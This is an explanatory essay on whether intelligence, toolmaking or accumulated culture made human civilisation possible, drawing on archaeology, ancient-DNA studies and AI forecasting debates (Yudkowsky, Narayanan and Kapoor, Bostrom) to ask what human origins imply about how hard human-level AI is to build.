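# Intelligence, Tool Use and the Origins of Civilisation, and What They Say About the Difficulty of Human-Level AI

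## What do the claims about intelligence and tools say?

Humans are the only species to have built cities, kept written records or left the planet, although they share most of their genes with their closest living relatives, chimpanzees and bonobos. Archaeologists, psychologists and biologists disagree about what made the difference. The main candidates are individual intelligence, toolmaking, the ability to learn from other people, farming and writing, and physical features such as sweating, which lets humans run long distances in the heat.

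The question also matters to people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI). They want to know how hard it will be to reach human-level capability, meaning that a machine can match people across nearly all cognitive work, and human evolution is the only known process that has produced minds of that level from simpler ones. In their debate, some attribute humans' power to intelligence. Others attribute it to tools and accumulated knowledge, arguing that brains like ours existed for a very long time before humans achieved much with them.

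### The two claims

The best-known case for intelligence is *The Power of Intelligence*, a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2007. It is published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded and that studies the risks of advanced AI. He begins with the long contest between predators and prey, in which some species evolved shells, others evolved ways to crack them, and no lineage ever won outright. Humans then appeared, without armour, claws or venom. Their fingers could not cut stone, their bodies could not produce enough heat to melt metal, and their anatomy gave them no access to DNA. Anyone who ranked species by their bodies would have ruled out quarrying, metalwork and genetic engineering for humans, yet humans went on to do all three, far faster than natural selection could have adapted their bodies to these tasks.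 Yudkowsky therefore credits the brain, and in particular its power to search through chains of cause and effect for a way to do something that looks impossible.

Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that success takes more than intelligence, since a gun beats a clever man and an AI would have no money. He answers that people thought up both guns and money. He argues that a single ability enabled people to tame fire, cultivate wheat, build aeroplanes and end smallpox, and that a machine with this ability would not need a robot body to matter. Sotala argues similarly in *Why care about artificial intelligence?* from how quickly *Homo sapiens* came to dominate the Earth. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeated the claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

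Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, hold the opposing view. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes capability from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings, and traces human power to the use of tools. They think "superintelligence" stops making sense as a concept once the two are separated. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they add that worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level capability) often "conflate capabilities with power". They argue that keeping the two distinct makes it possible to reject the idea of a single critical point in the development of AI.

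Part of their reasoning concerns what limits people's performance. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which share a title with the essay, Narayanan gives three examples. Chess players are limited by computation, medical researchers are limited by knowledge, and writing has limits inherent in the task. He argues that most tasks are unlike chess. The slides don't discuss prehistory, but the distinction applies there too. A brilliant person in the Ice Age could not have worked out how to smelt iron by thought alone. Somebody had to try different ores, fuels and draughts of air, and others had to remember the results.

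Both claims leave something unexplained. Yudkowsky's list combines feats that happened hundreds of thousands of years apart. People used fire far back in the Old Stone Age and ended smallpox in the 1970s, so if one ability made both possible, something else must explain the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor have the opposite problem. Chimpanzees live among sticks and stones, and a few have grown up with human tools and teachers, yet none has started a technology that its descendants improved. Whatever allows people to accumulate tools must therefore lie at least partly in the brain. Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor have so far mostly focused on other points. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, attributes their essay's popularity to people wishing it were true, which doesn't address the historical claim.

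### Civilisation, intelligence and culture

The two camps disagree partly because they use some words differently, and "civilisation" is the easiest of these to define. In *The Urban Revolution*, Childe (1950) listed ten traits that distinguished the earliest cities from any village. *V. Gordon Childe and the Urban Revolution* describes Childe's article as one of the most heavily cited by any archaeologist, and later work such as *Criteria of Complexity in Evolution* still restates the ten traits as criteria of civilisation.

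Childe compared Egypt, Mesopotamia, the Indus valley and the Maya of Central America, which he took to be independent of one another, and kept only the traits all four shared. The first is size. He estimated that Sumerian cities, in what is now southern Iraq, had between 7,000 and 20,000 people, while an average village of the Neolithic (the New Stone Age, when farming began) had 200 to 400. The cities also housed full-time specialists who produced no food, including craftsmen, merchants, officials and priests. Farmers gave a surplus to a god or a king as tithe or tax. This surplus supported monumental building, professional artists, regular imports from far away and a ruling class that did no manual work. Temple and palace officials needed records that their colleagues and successors could read, so they invented writing and numerals, which they then used to develop arithmetic, geometry,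 astronomy and the calendar. Finally, people belonged to a city because they lived there, under a state, whereas they had belonged to a village through kinship.

Most of the list depends on a food surplus. Childe observed that among the Ona of Tierra del Fuego, an expert maker of flint arrowheads still had to spend most of his time hunting, because his neighbours had too little spare food to feed him. Such a society can have experts and even chiefs, but it can't support full-time specialists.

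Archaeologists like to use writing as a sign of civilisation because it is easy to recognise at a dig site. But in an argument about causes, including writing in the definition assumes from the start that no civilisation can do without it. A more neutral definition, which keeps the economic and political core of Childe's list, is a society with cities, specialised work, stored surplus, government and accumulating technology.

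Intelligence is harder to define. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing about the prospect of machines that outdo people, use a definition from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who found that definitions across the cognitive sciences converge on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition works well for machines because it does not depend on consciousness or resemblance to a human mind, but it works badly for the historical question because anyone with more power can achieve more goals, and so counts as more intelligent. The podcast host Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, pointed out that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence is the ability to get things done, then the claim that intelligence gave humans their power is true by definition, and no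 archaeological evidence could count against it.

A testable claim needs a narrower sense of "intelligence", such as how well an individual learns, reasons, plans and solves unfamiliar problems with its own brain, not counting its tools or what others have taught it. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, since any adult who takes a test has had years of teaching, but it is still worth making. In the essay that MIRI published, Yudkowsky mocks people who treat charisma as separate from intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". But brains do much besides solve problems. If "intelligence" covers everything a brain does, including remembering how one's grandmother prepared a poisonous root, then learning from others is itself a form of intelligence and the two camps have little left to disagree about.

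The claims about human origins concern the power of a species, so the fact that clever individuals often end up poor and obscure is no objection to Yudkowsky. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. In Patel's telling, the intelligence of many people like Trevithick helped Britain build a global empire. This suggests that intelligence turns into power through other people, by cooperation and shared technique.

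Tool use is handling an outside object to get something done, as when a chimpanzee cracks a nut with a stone, and tool making means altering the object first. Neither requires improving on what the previous generation did, whereas cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Childe gives the example of measuring time. Modern Europeans use the Egyptians' calendar and the Sumerians' divisions of the day and the hour, with slight improvements, and their ancestors never had to repeat the observations behind them. In an extract published as *Childe on Writing in Ancient Sumeria and Egypt*, he holds that the economic revolution of the first cities was possible only because Sumerians, Egyptians and Indians had a "body of accumulated experience and applied science" to draw on. That puts him nearer to Narayanan and Kapoor than to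 Yudkowsky, although he was asking why people built cities when they did and not earlier, and never asked why apes built none.

### The order of events

The table gives round figures because skull volume varies a good deal within a species and new finds keep pushing the earliest dates back.

| Event | Approximate date | Typical brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee lineages split | 6 to 7 million years ago | under 400, judging by early fossils and living chimpanzees |
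| First stone tools | 3.3 million years ago (disputed); 2.6 million or earlier (widely accepted) | 400 to 550 |
| *Homo erectus* | 2 million years ago | about 600 in some early skulls, over 1,000 in later ones |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago | about 1,350 |
| Farming | 11,500 years ago | as today |
| First cities | 5,500 years ago | as today |
| Writing | 5,300 years ago | as today |

Childe, who wrote before radiocarbon dating transformed the subject, put the start of farming less than 10,000 years ago and the first cities about 5,000 years ago. His dates have held up less well than the order he described: in all four of his cases, farming villages came before cities, and writing appeared at about the same time as cities.

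The table gives each camp some support. Brain volume grew to about three and a half times its starting size, and only in the lineage that later built cities, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the growth ended long before the first cities. If *Homo sapiens* is 300,000 years old, about 96 per cent of its history had passed before anyone farmed, and cities have existed for less than the last 2 per cent. People in Uruk, the early Sumerian city, had brains about the same size as those of people who lived 200,000 years earlier and left behind stone tools and hearths. Volume is a crude measure, though, because a brain's wiring can change without the brain getting bigger. Wiring does not fossilise, so skulls alone cannot rule out an important late change.

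### Three meanings of "key threshold"

People on both sides talk about a key threshold that humans crossed, but they can mean different things by it. A necessary condition is one without which civilisation would not have arisen by any route. The last-arriving condition is the necessary condition that humans met last, so it determined when civilisation began. A sufficient condition is one that brings civilisation about whenever it holds.

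A fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat, and none of them is sufficient alone. In a barn full of dry hay, the fuel and oxygen are present all summer, and the barn burns when a spark supplies the heat. The same spark would go out on bare concrete. When a fire smoulders in a sealed room, the fuel and heat are already present, and the oxygen comes last, when somebody opens the door. The order in which the ingredients arrive can show when a fire started, but not which ingredient was hardest to obtain.

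When people say that intelligence was enough to produce technology, they usually mean that it was enough given other conditions, just as a spark is enough to burn down a barn given hay and air. The serious claim is that a human brain was enough for an animal that already had hands, lived in groups on dry land and had plenty of time, and nobody thinks that the same brain in a dolphin's body would have smelted copper.

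Childe's comparison of early cities shows how one might test for necessity. The cities of the Old World had metal, ploughs, sailing boats and wheeled vehicles, but the Maya built cities without them, so none of these was a requirement. This method is good at ruling out proposed requirements but much worse at confirming them, partly because there are so few independent cases (archaeologists now add China and the Andes to Childe's four). Human brains, hands and language were also present in every case, so comparing the cities cannot show which of those three mattered.

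With the meanings separated, the two claims conflict less than they seem to. It is hard to deny that human intelligence was necessary, but tools and accumulated knowledge could have been necessary too. The dates make the brain unlikely to have been the last condition met, unless it changed late in a way that left no trace in the skulls. Farming, or whatever made farming possible, is the more obvious candidate. The remaining dispute is over whether a brain like ours, in an animal that had hands and lived in groups, was sufficient for the rest to follow eventually. Yudkowsky's remark about guns implies that it was, since people with such brains would sooner or later invent guns. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on the inventions, and the best evidence for their view is how long those inventions took to appear.

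Forecasters care about the answer because evolution and the training of AI systems are both forms of search, in which many variants arise and the better ones survive. If a small change in an ape's brain was enough to produce everything that followed, human-level capability may be only a short step beyond animal-level capability, and a search that has reached animal level may soon reach human level. The history of the brain would then be direct evidence about how hard it is to build human-level AI. If most of what followed came from culture or circumstance, such as thousands of generations of teaching or a favourable climate, the same history is much weaker evidence. A brain of 1,350 cm³ would be one ingredient among several, and engineers who matched it would still need the others.

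## Are humans only just clever enough for civilisation?

Some forecasters think humans have about the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilisation. They reason that our ancestors slowly became cleverer until they could just manage it, and that too little time has passed since then for human brains to improve much further. If this minimal-intelligence argument is right, the human level is the one evolution happened to have reached when farming began, and brains or machines could go well beyond it.

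### The argument and its hidden premise

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he describes humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted on Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*). He says they filled that niche because they got there first, not because they were well adapted to it. People attribute a related version to the essayist Gwern Branwen: if a less intelligent ancestor could have built a civilisation, it would have done so, and its members would now face the same problems with less ability to solve them. On this view, we should expect people to find civilised life hard to manage.

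A 2018 blog post by bternarytau, *How intelligent are we?*, spells out most of the steps. As numbered premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Natural selection changes brains slowly, and needs hundreds of thousands of years to make a large difference to how well a species thinks.
2. Civilisation develops quickly once a species is able to start one. Humans went from the first farms to the present in about 12,000 years.
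3. A species that has only recently started a civilisation has therefore had no time to evolve far beyond the level at which it became able to.
4. Humans started theirs recently, so human intelligence is close to the minimum.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two unless intelligence was the last condition to be met, so that people started building a civilisation as soon as they were clever enough. If they were instead clever enough 100,000 years earlier and had to wait for something else, such as a milder climate, their brains could have kept improving in the meantime, and they would have started with more intelligence than they needed.

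Let *r* be the average rate at which selection raises intelligence, *W* the time between humans becoming clever enough for civilisation and starting one, and *D* the time since then. Human intelligence now exceeds the minimum for civilisation by *r* × (*W* + *D*). The argument depends on two assumptions about prehistory, that *W* is zero and that *r* is small, and either could be wrong.

Bostrom came close to stating the hidden premise five years before his book, in a short essay also titled *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009). He called human brain power arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. But a factor can slow every stage of a process without being the last to arrive. Better brains might have shortened the time between the first farm and the first city even if the climate determined when farming could begin.

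The minimum intelligence needed for civilisation also depends on how many people there are. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve and that some invention needs a person three standard deviations above the average, which is about one person in 740. If the average fell by one standard deviation, only one in 32,000 would qualify, but a population 43 times as large would still have as many such people. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks estimates that the human population grew more than a hundredfold as hunter-gatherers gave way to farms and cities. A less intelligent species living in large, dense settlements might therefore make inventions that a more intelligent one living in scattered bands could not, although it would first have to find a way to feed that many people.

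### Reay's reply

In 2012 Douglas Reay wrote a detailed reply that challenged the hidden premise. He started with the Sumerian city of Ur, which was a trading village around 4000 BCE and the centre of a city-state by 3000 BCE. He thought Ur was the first known city whose mixture of trade, writing, specialised work, hierarchy and religion demonstrably spread elsewhere, though not necessarily the first city. Each of these elements was older than Ur, so he suggested that together they had reached a critical mass there.

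Archaeologists usually give that role to Uruk, which grew large centuries earlier. Reay's figures for Ur at its height are also hard to believe, since 65,000 people on 54 acres would be about 300,000 per square kilometre, several times the density of any large modern city. Neither error weakens his case much, because the rest of it concerns what any early city needed to feed its people.

To keep thousands of people in one place for generations, farmers need a food supply that they can expand, renew and predict. To survive a famine year, they need a crop that can be stored for several years, such as wheat or barley rather than bananas. Growing several such crops protects against pests, while irrigation, manure or floods keep the fields productive. Storage improved in small steps, from crude stone pits around 9500 BCE to buildings with raised floors and sealed jars by 6000 BCE, which could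 preserve 80 tons of wheat for four years. Reay saw no stage at which people had to become cleverer to make further progress. He explained the timing mainly by the settled climate that followed the last glacial period, and the place by the unusual variety of grains in the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the Nile valley to the Persian Gulf.

But the climate had also been warm in the interglacial that began about 130,000 years ago, and if brains were already good enough, we need to explain why nobody built cities then. Reay admitted that people might have since become more intelligent, better at paying attention or more willing to live under written laws. He found no evidence for any of these, and proposed a change in body chemistry instead. The brain needs docosahexaenoic acid (DHA), a fatty acid that is plentiful in fish. According to Reay, humans acquired a gene about 80,000 years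 ago that let them make DHA from other foods, so they could leave the lakes and rivers of central Africa, cross the dry country to the north and reach the Fertile Crescent.

This part of the reply is mistaken. Mammals in general can make some DHA from plant fats, using enzymes that the FADS genes encode, so humans did not need a new gene for it. A variant of those genes that makes the conversion more efficient did spread among humans, but most Indigenous Americans carry the older, less efficient form, and their ancestors still built cities in Mexico and the Andes. The route is also wrong. Archaeologists have found *Homo sapiens* skeletons roughly 90,000 to 120,000 years old in the Skhul and Qafzeh caves in Israel, so people had reached the edge of the Fertile Crescent before Reay's gene could have helped them get there.

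Reay's figure for hunter-gatherer population density is further off. Using the San of southern Africa as a guide, he put it at one person per acre, or about 250 per square kilometre, which is not far below the United Kingdom's density today. Ethnographers who counted San groups in the Kalahari found about one person per six square kilometres, so his figure is more than a thousand times too high. If anything, the correction helps his case, because the more thinly foragers lived, the larger the rise in population density that a storable surplus of grain has to explain.

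Reay's last point was about the brain's energy use. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its oxygen. He argued that gene variants that raise intelligence must usually have some drawback, or they would already have replaced the alternatives, and that one likely drawback is a brain that needs more energy. When food became easier to get, such variants could spread within a few generations. He concluded that if people had had the full modern set of variants 100,000 years ago, they would not have built a civilisation much sooner.

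Critics objected to this because the minimal-intelligence argument concerns how clever people were, whatever the reason. If better food raised intelligence, through selection or by nourishing children better, intelligence could still have been the last condition to be met, even if the genes had been there all along. This is unlikely for the beginning of farming, though, because the skeletons of many early European farmers show signs of poor nutrition.

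### Could people have farmed earlier?

Without the DHA gene, Reay has no explanation for the earlier warm period. But better evidence for his main claim came up when the same dispute resumed in 2025. People in perhaps ten or more regions took up farming independently, many of them within a few thousand years of one another. The land bridge between Asia and America had flooded by about 11,000 BCE, before farming began in either the Fertile Crescent or Mexico. It would be a big coincidence if separated populations all crossed the same mental threshold at nearly the same time. A change that affected all of them, such as the end of the glacial climate, is a more natural explanation, and it only works if people everywhere were already clever enough to farm.

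New Guinea gives a rough idea of how long humans were able to farm before they started. The ancestors of its people parted from those of western Asians at least 50,000 years ago, and each group later invented farming. It is simpler to suppose that their common ancestors already had the necessary ability than that each group evolved it separately. If they did, people were capable of farming for roughly 40,000 years before anyone did it, and intelligence was not the last condition to be met.

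Defenders of the argument reply that 40,000 years is very little evolutionary time. Even the last glacial period, from about 115,000 to 12,000 years ago, was less than 2 per cent of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. If intelligence rose steadily after the split, less than 2 per cent of the total rise happened during that period. Defenders also argue that Reay's question supports their side. If people had been clever enough long before the ice, they could have farmed in the previous warm period, which lasted longer than the present one has so far. Archaeologists have found no sign that they did, so the defenders infer that humans crossed the threshold at some point between the two warm periods.

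This is a good reply, but limited intelligence need not be the reason for the missing farms. People in the earlier warm period were few, and they may have lacked techniques for gathering, grinding and storing seeds that later foragers had built up. There is also some reason to think that they had modern abilities. The deepest division among living people, between the ancestors of the San and everyone else, probably began more than 200,000 years ago, and children from every population learn to read and do arithmetic when taught. This evidence is only suggestive, because groups have interbred since then and learning what a civilisation already knows is easier than starting one.

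The defenders could concede all of this and keep most of their conclusion. Even if people had been clever enough for the entire 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, the delay before civilisation would cover less than 5 per cent of the time since the split from chimpanzees. So humans could still be fairly near the minimum intelligence for civilisation, even though the hidden premise is probably false. The conclusion then depends on whether intelligence rose at a steady rate, which we can't determine from skulls.

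### What ancient DNA can show about the last 10,000 years

Geneticists can now measure part of that history directly. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. Migration makes selection hard to detect, because newcomers can make a gene variant common simply by bringing it with them. For each variant, the team therefore tested whether when a person lived helped to predict its frequency, after allowing for how everyone in the sample was related. A variant that kept rising or falling in many separate populations was probably under selection.

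They found 479 regions of the genome with strong evidence of selection, compared with 21 in the most productive earlier study. These regions include the FADS genes, so people in this part of the world were still adapting to changes in dietary fat long after Reay's date. Before these results, many geneticists thought recent adaptation was rare, and *Where are the recent selective sweeps?* tries to explain why so few regions seemed to have been under selection in the past 5,000 years.

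Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, so the team also used polygenic scores. A polygenic score adds up a person's variants, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with a trait among people alive today. Over 10,000 years the average score rose by 0.74 standard deviations for intelligence-test performance, 1.12 for household income and 0.63 for years of schooling. The score for brain volume did not change significantly.

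Taken at face value, this counts against claims that natural selection is too slow to matter here, such as bternarytau's that 12,000 years was too short for noticeable progress. But a change of 0.74 standard deviations in the score implies a much smaller change in intelligence, because scores of this kind account for perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the differences in test results among living Europeans. The predicted change would be about three IQ points. The real change could have been larger, if variants that the score misses changed in the same direction, or it could have been zero.

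It could have been zero because the scores may partly measure something else. The geneticist Sasha Gusev explains the problem in *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*. Northern Europeans are taller than southern Europeans. Suppose the whole difference came from diet. A study that pooled the two groups would still find that any variant more common in the north was associated with height, and a score built from such variants would reflect ancestry but appear to reflect genes for height. Two papers in 2019 showed that this kind of error had produced nearly all of the signal of rapid selection on height in Europe, which geneticists had accepted for years. Researchers can reduce the error by comparing members of the same family. Gusev reports that when Tan and colleagues did so in 2024, more than 60 per cent of the measured genetic effects on cognitive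 performance looked like confounding. He also cites work from 2025 that found traces of the same distortion in ancient DNA.

Gusev's essay is a general warning and does not address the *Nature* paper. Akbari and colleagues knew of this danger. When they looked at height without correcting for ancestry, they too found an enormous trend, and it vanished once they corrected for it. They repeated the analysis of years of schooling with weights from East Asian studies, where errors about European ancestry should not carry over, and still found a rise. It also appeared with weights from family studies, but only weakly, at a level that chance would produce two or three times in a hundred. Ancestry alone therefore probably doesn't explain the schooling result. The intelligence score has less independent support, although it overlaps a good deal with the schooling score.

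Even a real signal doesn't show which trait selection was acting on, since intelligence tests and modern household incomes didn't exist in the Bronze Age. Akbari and colleagues point out that the variants behind all three rising scores overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk factors for type 2 diabetes, so selection could have favoured a healthier metabolism and changed the intelligence score as a side effect. Hawks welcomes the evidence that evolution has sped up, but cautions that combinations of neighbouring variants differ between populations, so a score that works in modern Britain may mean little for a farmer who died 7,000 years ago. He thinks the people who left most descendants were those who chose to live in growing societies and put up with the drawbacks, and that any variants linked to those choices spread as a by-product.

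The dates also do little to support the minimal-intelligence argument. In *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, Dwarkesh Patel introduces his interview with David Reich, a senior author of the study, by saying that most of the rise in the cognitive score happened between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago. The first cities were already at least 1,500 years old by then. Selection in that period can't have made them possible, and it may well have been a response to life in crowded farming societies.

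We also cannot project the recent rate backwards. At 0.74 standard deviations every 10,000 years, the score would have risen by more than seven standard deviations over the last glacial period, which is not believable. Selection pressures must have changed over time, as the study acknowledges. In the interview, Reich describes the older view that humans reached some kind of optimum a few hundred thousand years ago and changed little afterwards. If that was true of intelligence, it stopped rising because of the disadvantages of a large brain, and it would be a coincidence if it stopped just above the minimum for civilisation.

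We can't test this with DNA from the past 18,000 years, because the ability to farm is probably older than that. *10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating* (Whalen, 2026) quotes Reich as saying the most important period in human evolution was 1 to 2 million years ago, too long ago to study with ancient DNA.

### What the argument implies for AI

If humans are near the minimum intelligence for civilisation, greater intelligence is very likely possible. As bternarytau observes, it would be strange if the least intelligence that can start a civilisation were also the most that physics allows. But the case for greater intelligence doesn't depend on humans being near the minimum. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on the food one body can find, and neither limit applies to a data centre. Even if people had been clever enough for civilisation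 half a million years before they built one, that would not show that they had reached a ceiling.

Human intelligence may be close to the minimum needed to build a civilisation and still be hard for engineers to reach. Evolution may have needed an immense amount of trial and error, or a great deal of luck, to produce even that minimum. The argument starts from a species that was already nearly clever enough, so it leaves open how hard it was to produce one and how hard human-level AI would be to build.

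## What did tool making add, and when?

Tool making is an old answer to the question of what separates humans from other animals, and archaeologists can test it better than most answers because stone survives where wood and hide rot. Stone tools appeared more than two million years before cities, so tool making was not the last condition for civilisation to be met. It was certainly necessary, if only because nobody can reap grain or build a temple with bare hands. It is less obvious whether it was sufficient, meaning that a species that starts to shape stone will eventually improve its tools until it has ploughs and cities.

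### The oldest stone tools

The oldest claimed stone tools come from Lomekwi 3, a site in northern Kenya about 3.3 million years old. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) describes sharp flakes more than 10 cm long and stones that could have been used to pound food. Other archaeologists dispute the find, mainly because they doubt that the stones came from an undisturbed layer of that age.

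Few people doubt the evidence for the Oldowan, a toolmaking technique named after Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. The maker holds a cobble in one hand and hits it with another stone to knock off sharp flakes that can cut meat or plants. The oldest known Oldowan site, Nyayanga in Kenya, may be up to 2.9 million years old.

Most early sites record a single moment, but Namorotukunan, also in northern Kenya, has three layers of tools, about 2.75, 2.6 and 2.44 million years old. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,290 artefacts from the site. Sharp flakes and fragments made up between 79 and 94 per cent of each collection. The makers favoured chalcedony, a fine-grained rock that breaks predictably, and chose it far more often than its share of the nearby gravel would predict. Bones from the middle layer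 carry butchery marks. Around the time of the oldest tools, the climate dried sharply. Yearly rainfall fell from as much as 855 mm to under 300 mm, and grassland and scrub replaced a wet floodplain. Through these changes, the toolmakers kept making the same flakes in the same way for 300,000 years, about as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

Braun and his colleagues now think the makers handed the technique down, rather than each generation working it out again. He told 404 Media that constant reinvention had seemed a sensible explanation while the known sites were few and scattered. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* extends the case, finding no real break in African stone-tool making between about 3.3 and 1.5 million years ago. But an unbroken record is weak evidence that the technique was handed down, because one that any individual could easily rediscover would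 also leave an unbroken record.

Wild capuchins in Brazil smash stones together and knock off flakes that look very like early human ones, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Wild monkeys make sharp stone tools, but they might not realize it* (2016). *Flake production* (2025) concludes that accidental flakes are a universal by-product of primates pounding with a stone hammer and anvil, and that early tool making may have begun this way. The Namorotukunan collections as a whole differ from monkeys' in shape and technique, although individual flakes overlap, so the tools are not simply debris from nut cracking. The step from producing a sharp flake to picking it up and cutting something remains unexplained, and researchers who study the monkeys can still only speculate about it, according to Scientific American's *What Stone-Wielding Macaques Can Tell Us about Early Human Tool Use*.

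### Toolmakers with small brains

Tool making did not require a large brain. The earliest known tools date from 3.3 million years ago, and the only members of the human lineage known from that time had brains no bigger than those of living African apes, according to *Nut Cracking Tools Used by Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Their Comparison*. Up to 15 species in that lineage lived during the Oldowan, so archaeologists rarely know which one made a given tool, but the likely makers had a wide range of brain sizes.

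| Likely maker | Tools | Approximate brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | possibly Lomekwi | 450 |
| *Paranthropus boisei* | probably Oldowan | 500 |
| *Homo habilis* | Oldowan | 500 to 700 |
| *Homo erectus* | hand axes | 600 to over 1,000 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | simple flakes | 420 |
| *Homo sapiens* | everything since | 1,350 |

*Homo floresiensis* is the most striking case because it lived so recently. Adults stood about a metre tall and survived on the Indonesian island of Flores until roughly 60,000 years ago. Excavators found thousands of flaked stones in the cave that held their bones. Some researchers think they descended from *Homo erectus* and shrank on the island, while others think their ancestors had always been small. On either view, a brain the size of a chimpanzee's, though perhaps wired quite differently, was enough to sustain a stone technology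 for a very long time.

Living animals show how far tool making can go without leading to civilisation. New Caledonian crows make tools with brains that weigh less than 10 grams. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik gave a captive crow called Betty a straight wire and placed a small bucket of food at the bottom of a tube. In nine of ten valid trials she bent the wire into a hook and lifted the bucket out. In 2018 Auguste von Bayern and colleagues put food beyond the reach of eight crows and gave them short pieces that slotted together. Four of the crows joined two pieces to make a long enough tool, and one went on to join three and then four.

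Apes find it harder to make stone tools. In 2021 Elisa Bandini and colleagues tested eleven chimpanzees that had no experience of making sharp stone flakes. The chimpanzees had the materials and a reason to cut something, but none made a flake or used the ones the experimenters had made for them. Kanzi, a bonobo whom people had raised and trained, did learn to strike flakes and cut a cord with them, so an ape with a good teacher can learn the task. The first stoneworkers had no human teachers, so something separated them from chimpanzees. Their brains weren't much larger, though, and the difference didn't quickly lead to anything else.

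Tool making alone is therefore not enough for civilisation, or even for better tools. This is a problem for a crude version of the case for tools, but not for Narayanan and Kapoor's, which attributes human power to technology that has built up over time. Neither a crow's hook nor an Oldowan flake is technology of that kind. To assess their version, we need to know when tools began to build up.

### The long reign of the hand axe

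The first obvious improvement on the Oldowan is the Acheulean hand axe, a large stone flaked on both faces to give a long cutting edge. The oldest examples, from Kenya, Ethiopia and Tanzania, are about 1.7 to 1.75 million years old, and archaeologists usually attribute them to *Homo erectus*. Making a good hand axe takes planning, because the maker has to thin the stone without snapping it, and each blow changes the angles available for the next.

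The basic design then changed very little. People in Africa were still making hand axes around 300,000 years ago, about 60,000 generations after the first ones. Over the same period the typical brain grew by half, from perhaps 800 cm³ to about 1,200. This counts against the idea that more intelligent animals quickly produce better technology. A few archaeologists have suggested that making hand axes was partly instinctive, as nest building is in birds.

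Stone tools did change during the stasis. Later hand axes are often thinner and more symmetrical, and by about 500,000 years ago some makers were preparing the edge of the stone before striking it. Surviving objects made from other materials show more invention. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Ancestors Were Making Bone Tools One Million Years Earlier Than Previously* describes dozens of shaped bones from East Africa, 1.5 million years old, including part of an elephant's upper foreleg. Key also lists barbed bone points by 800,000 years ago, fire by 780,000, and wooden structures, digging sticks and spears by at least 400,000. Most wooden tools have rotted, and nobody knows how many such inventions are missing, but even a generous list contains only a handful of inventions in a million years.

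### Counting the steps

The archaeologists Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps in making stone tools to find out when the tools became too elaborate for one person to invent. They published their method in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (2023). They listed 33 "procedural units", distinct actions such as hitting the stone with a hard hammer, turning it round, grinding an edge, heating the rock so that it flakes more easily, or pressing off small flakes with a point. They then read published excavation reports and marked each action as present or absent, following written rules about what counted as evidence. A tool-making sequence scores one point for each kind of action, however often the maker repeats it.

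For a baseline, the researchers also looked at tool making that doesn't depend on technique accumulated over generations. They counted the steps in the tool making of living primates and in experiments where either beginners had to work out flaking for themselves or someone struck flakes from a stone more or less at random. This baseline ranged from one to six steps, according to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

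*3.3 million years of stone tool complexity* (Paige and Perreault, 2024) compared the archaeological record with this baseline. The sample included 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert. Before 1.8 million years ago, sequences had two to four steps, well within what a beginner or a monkey can manage. From then until about 600,000 years ago, when most hand axes were made, they had four to seven steps, which barely exceeds the baseline. Later sequences had five to 18 steps.

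The extra steps belong to techniques such as Levallois, in which the maker shapes the whole core in advance. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* describes how the maker removes one set of flakes solely to make another set possible, until a final blow frees a finished tool. Composite tools, such as a stone blade fixed to a handle, appeared in the same broad period. The maker needed both parts and often a glue that required careful heating.

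The date of 600,000 years is sensitive to how the analysis is set up. Two years earlier, Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, had used nearly 1,200 collections to argue that people relied on cumulative culture by about 2 million years ago. His baselines then were primates and random flaking, without the human beginners. The samples and measures also differed, so the new baseline may not account for the whole shift of 1.4 million years. The beginners are also a questionable baseline, because they had modern brains and had grown up surrounded by knives. Even if they can reinvent Oldowan flaking, an australopith might not have been able to, so early toolmakers may have depended on one another more than the count implies.

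The sample is also uneven. It has no sites from South America, Asia or West Africa, and archaeologists tend to describe the more elaborate items in a collection and skip the plain ones. A count of actions also ignores how the actions fit together, so it may understate the skill of hand axe makers. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* instead measures complexity by the number of nested levels of goals and sub-goals. By that measure, striking a flake involves four levels in the Oldowan and six in the late Acheulean.

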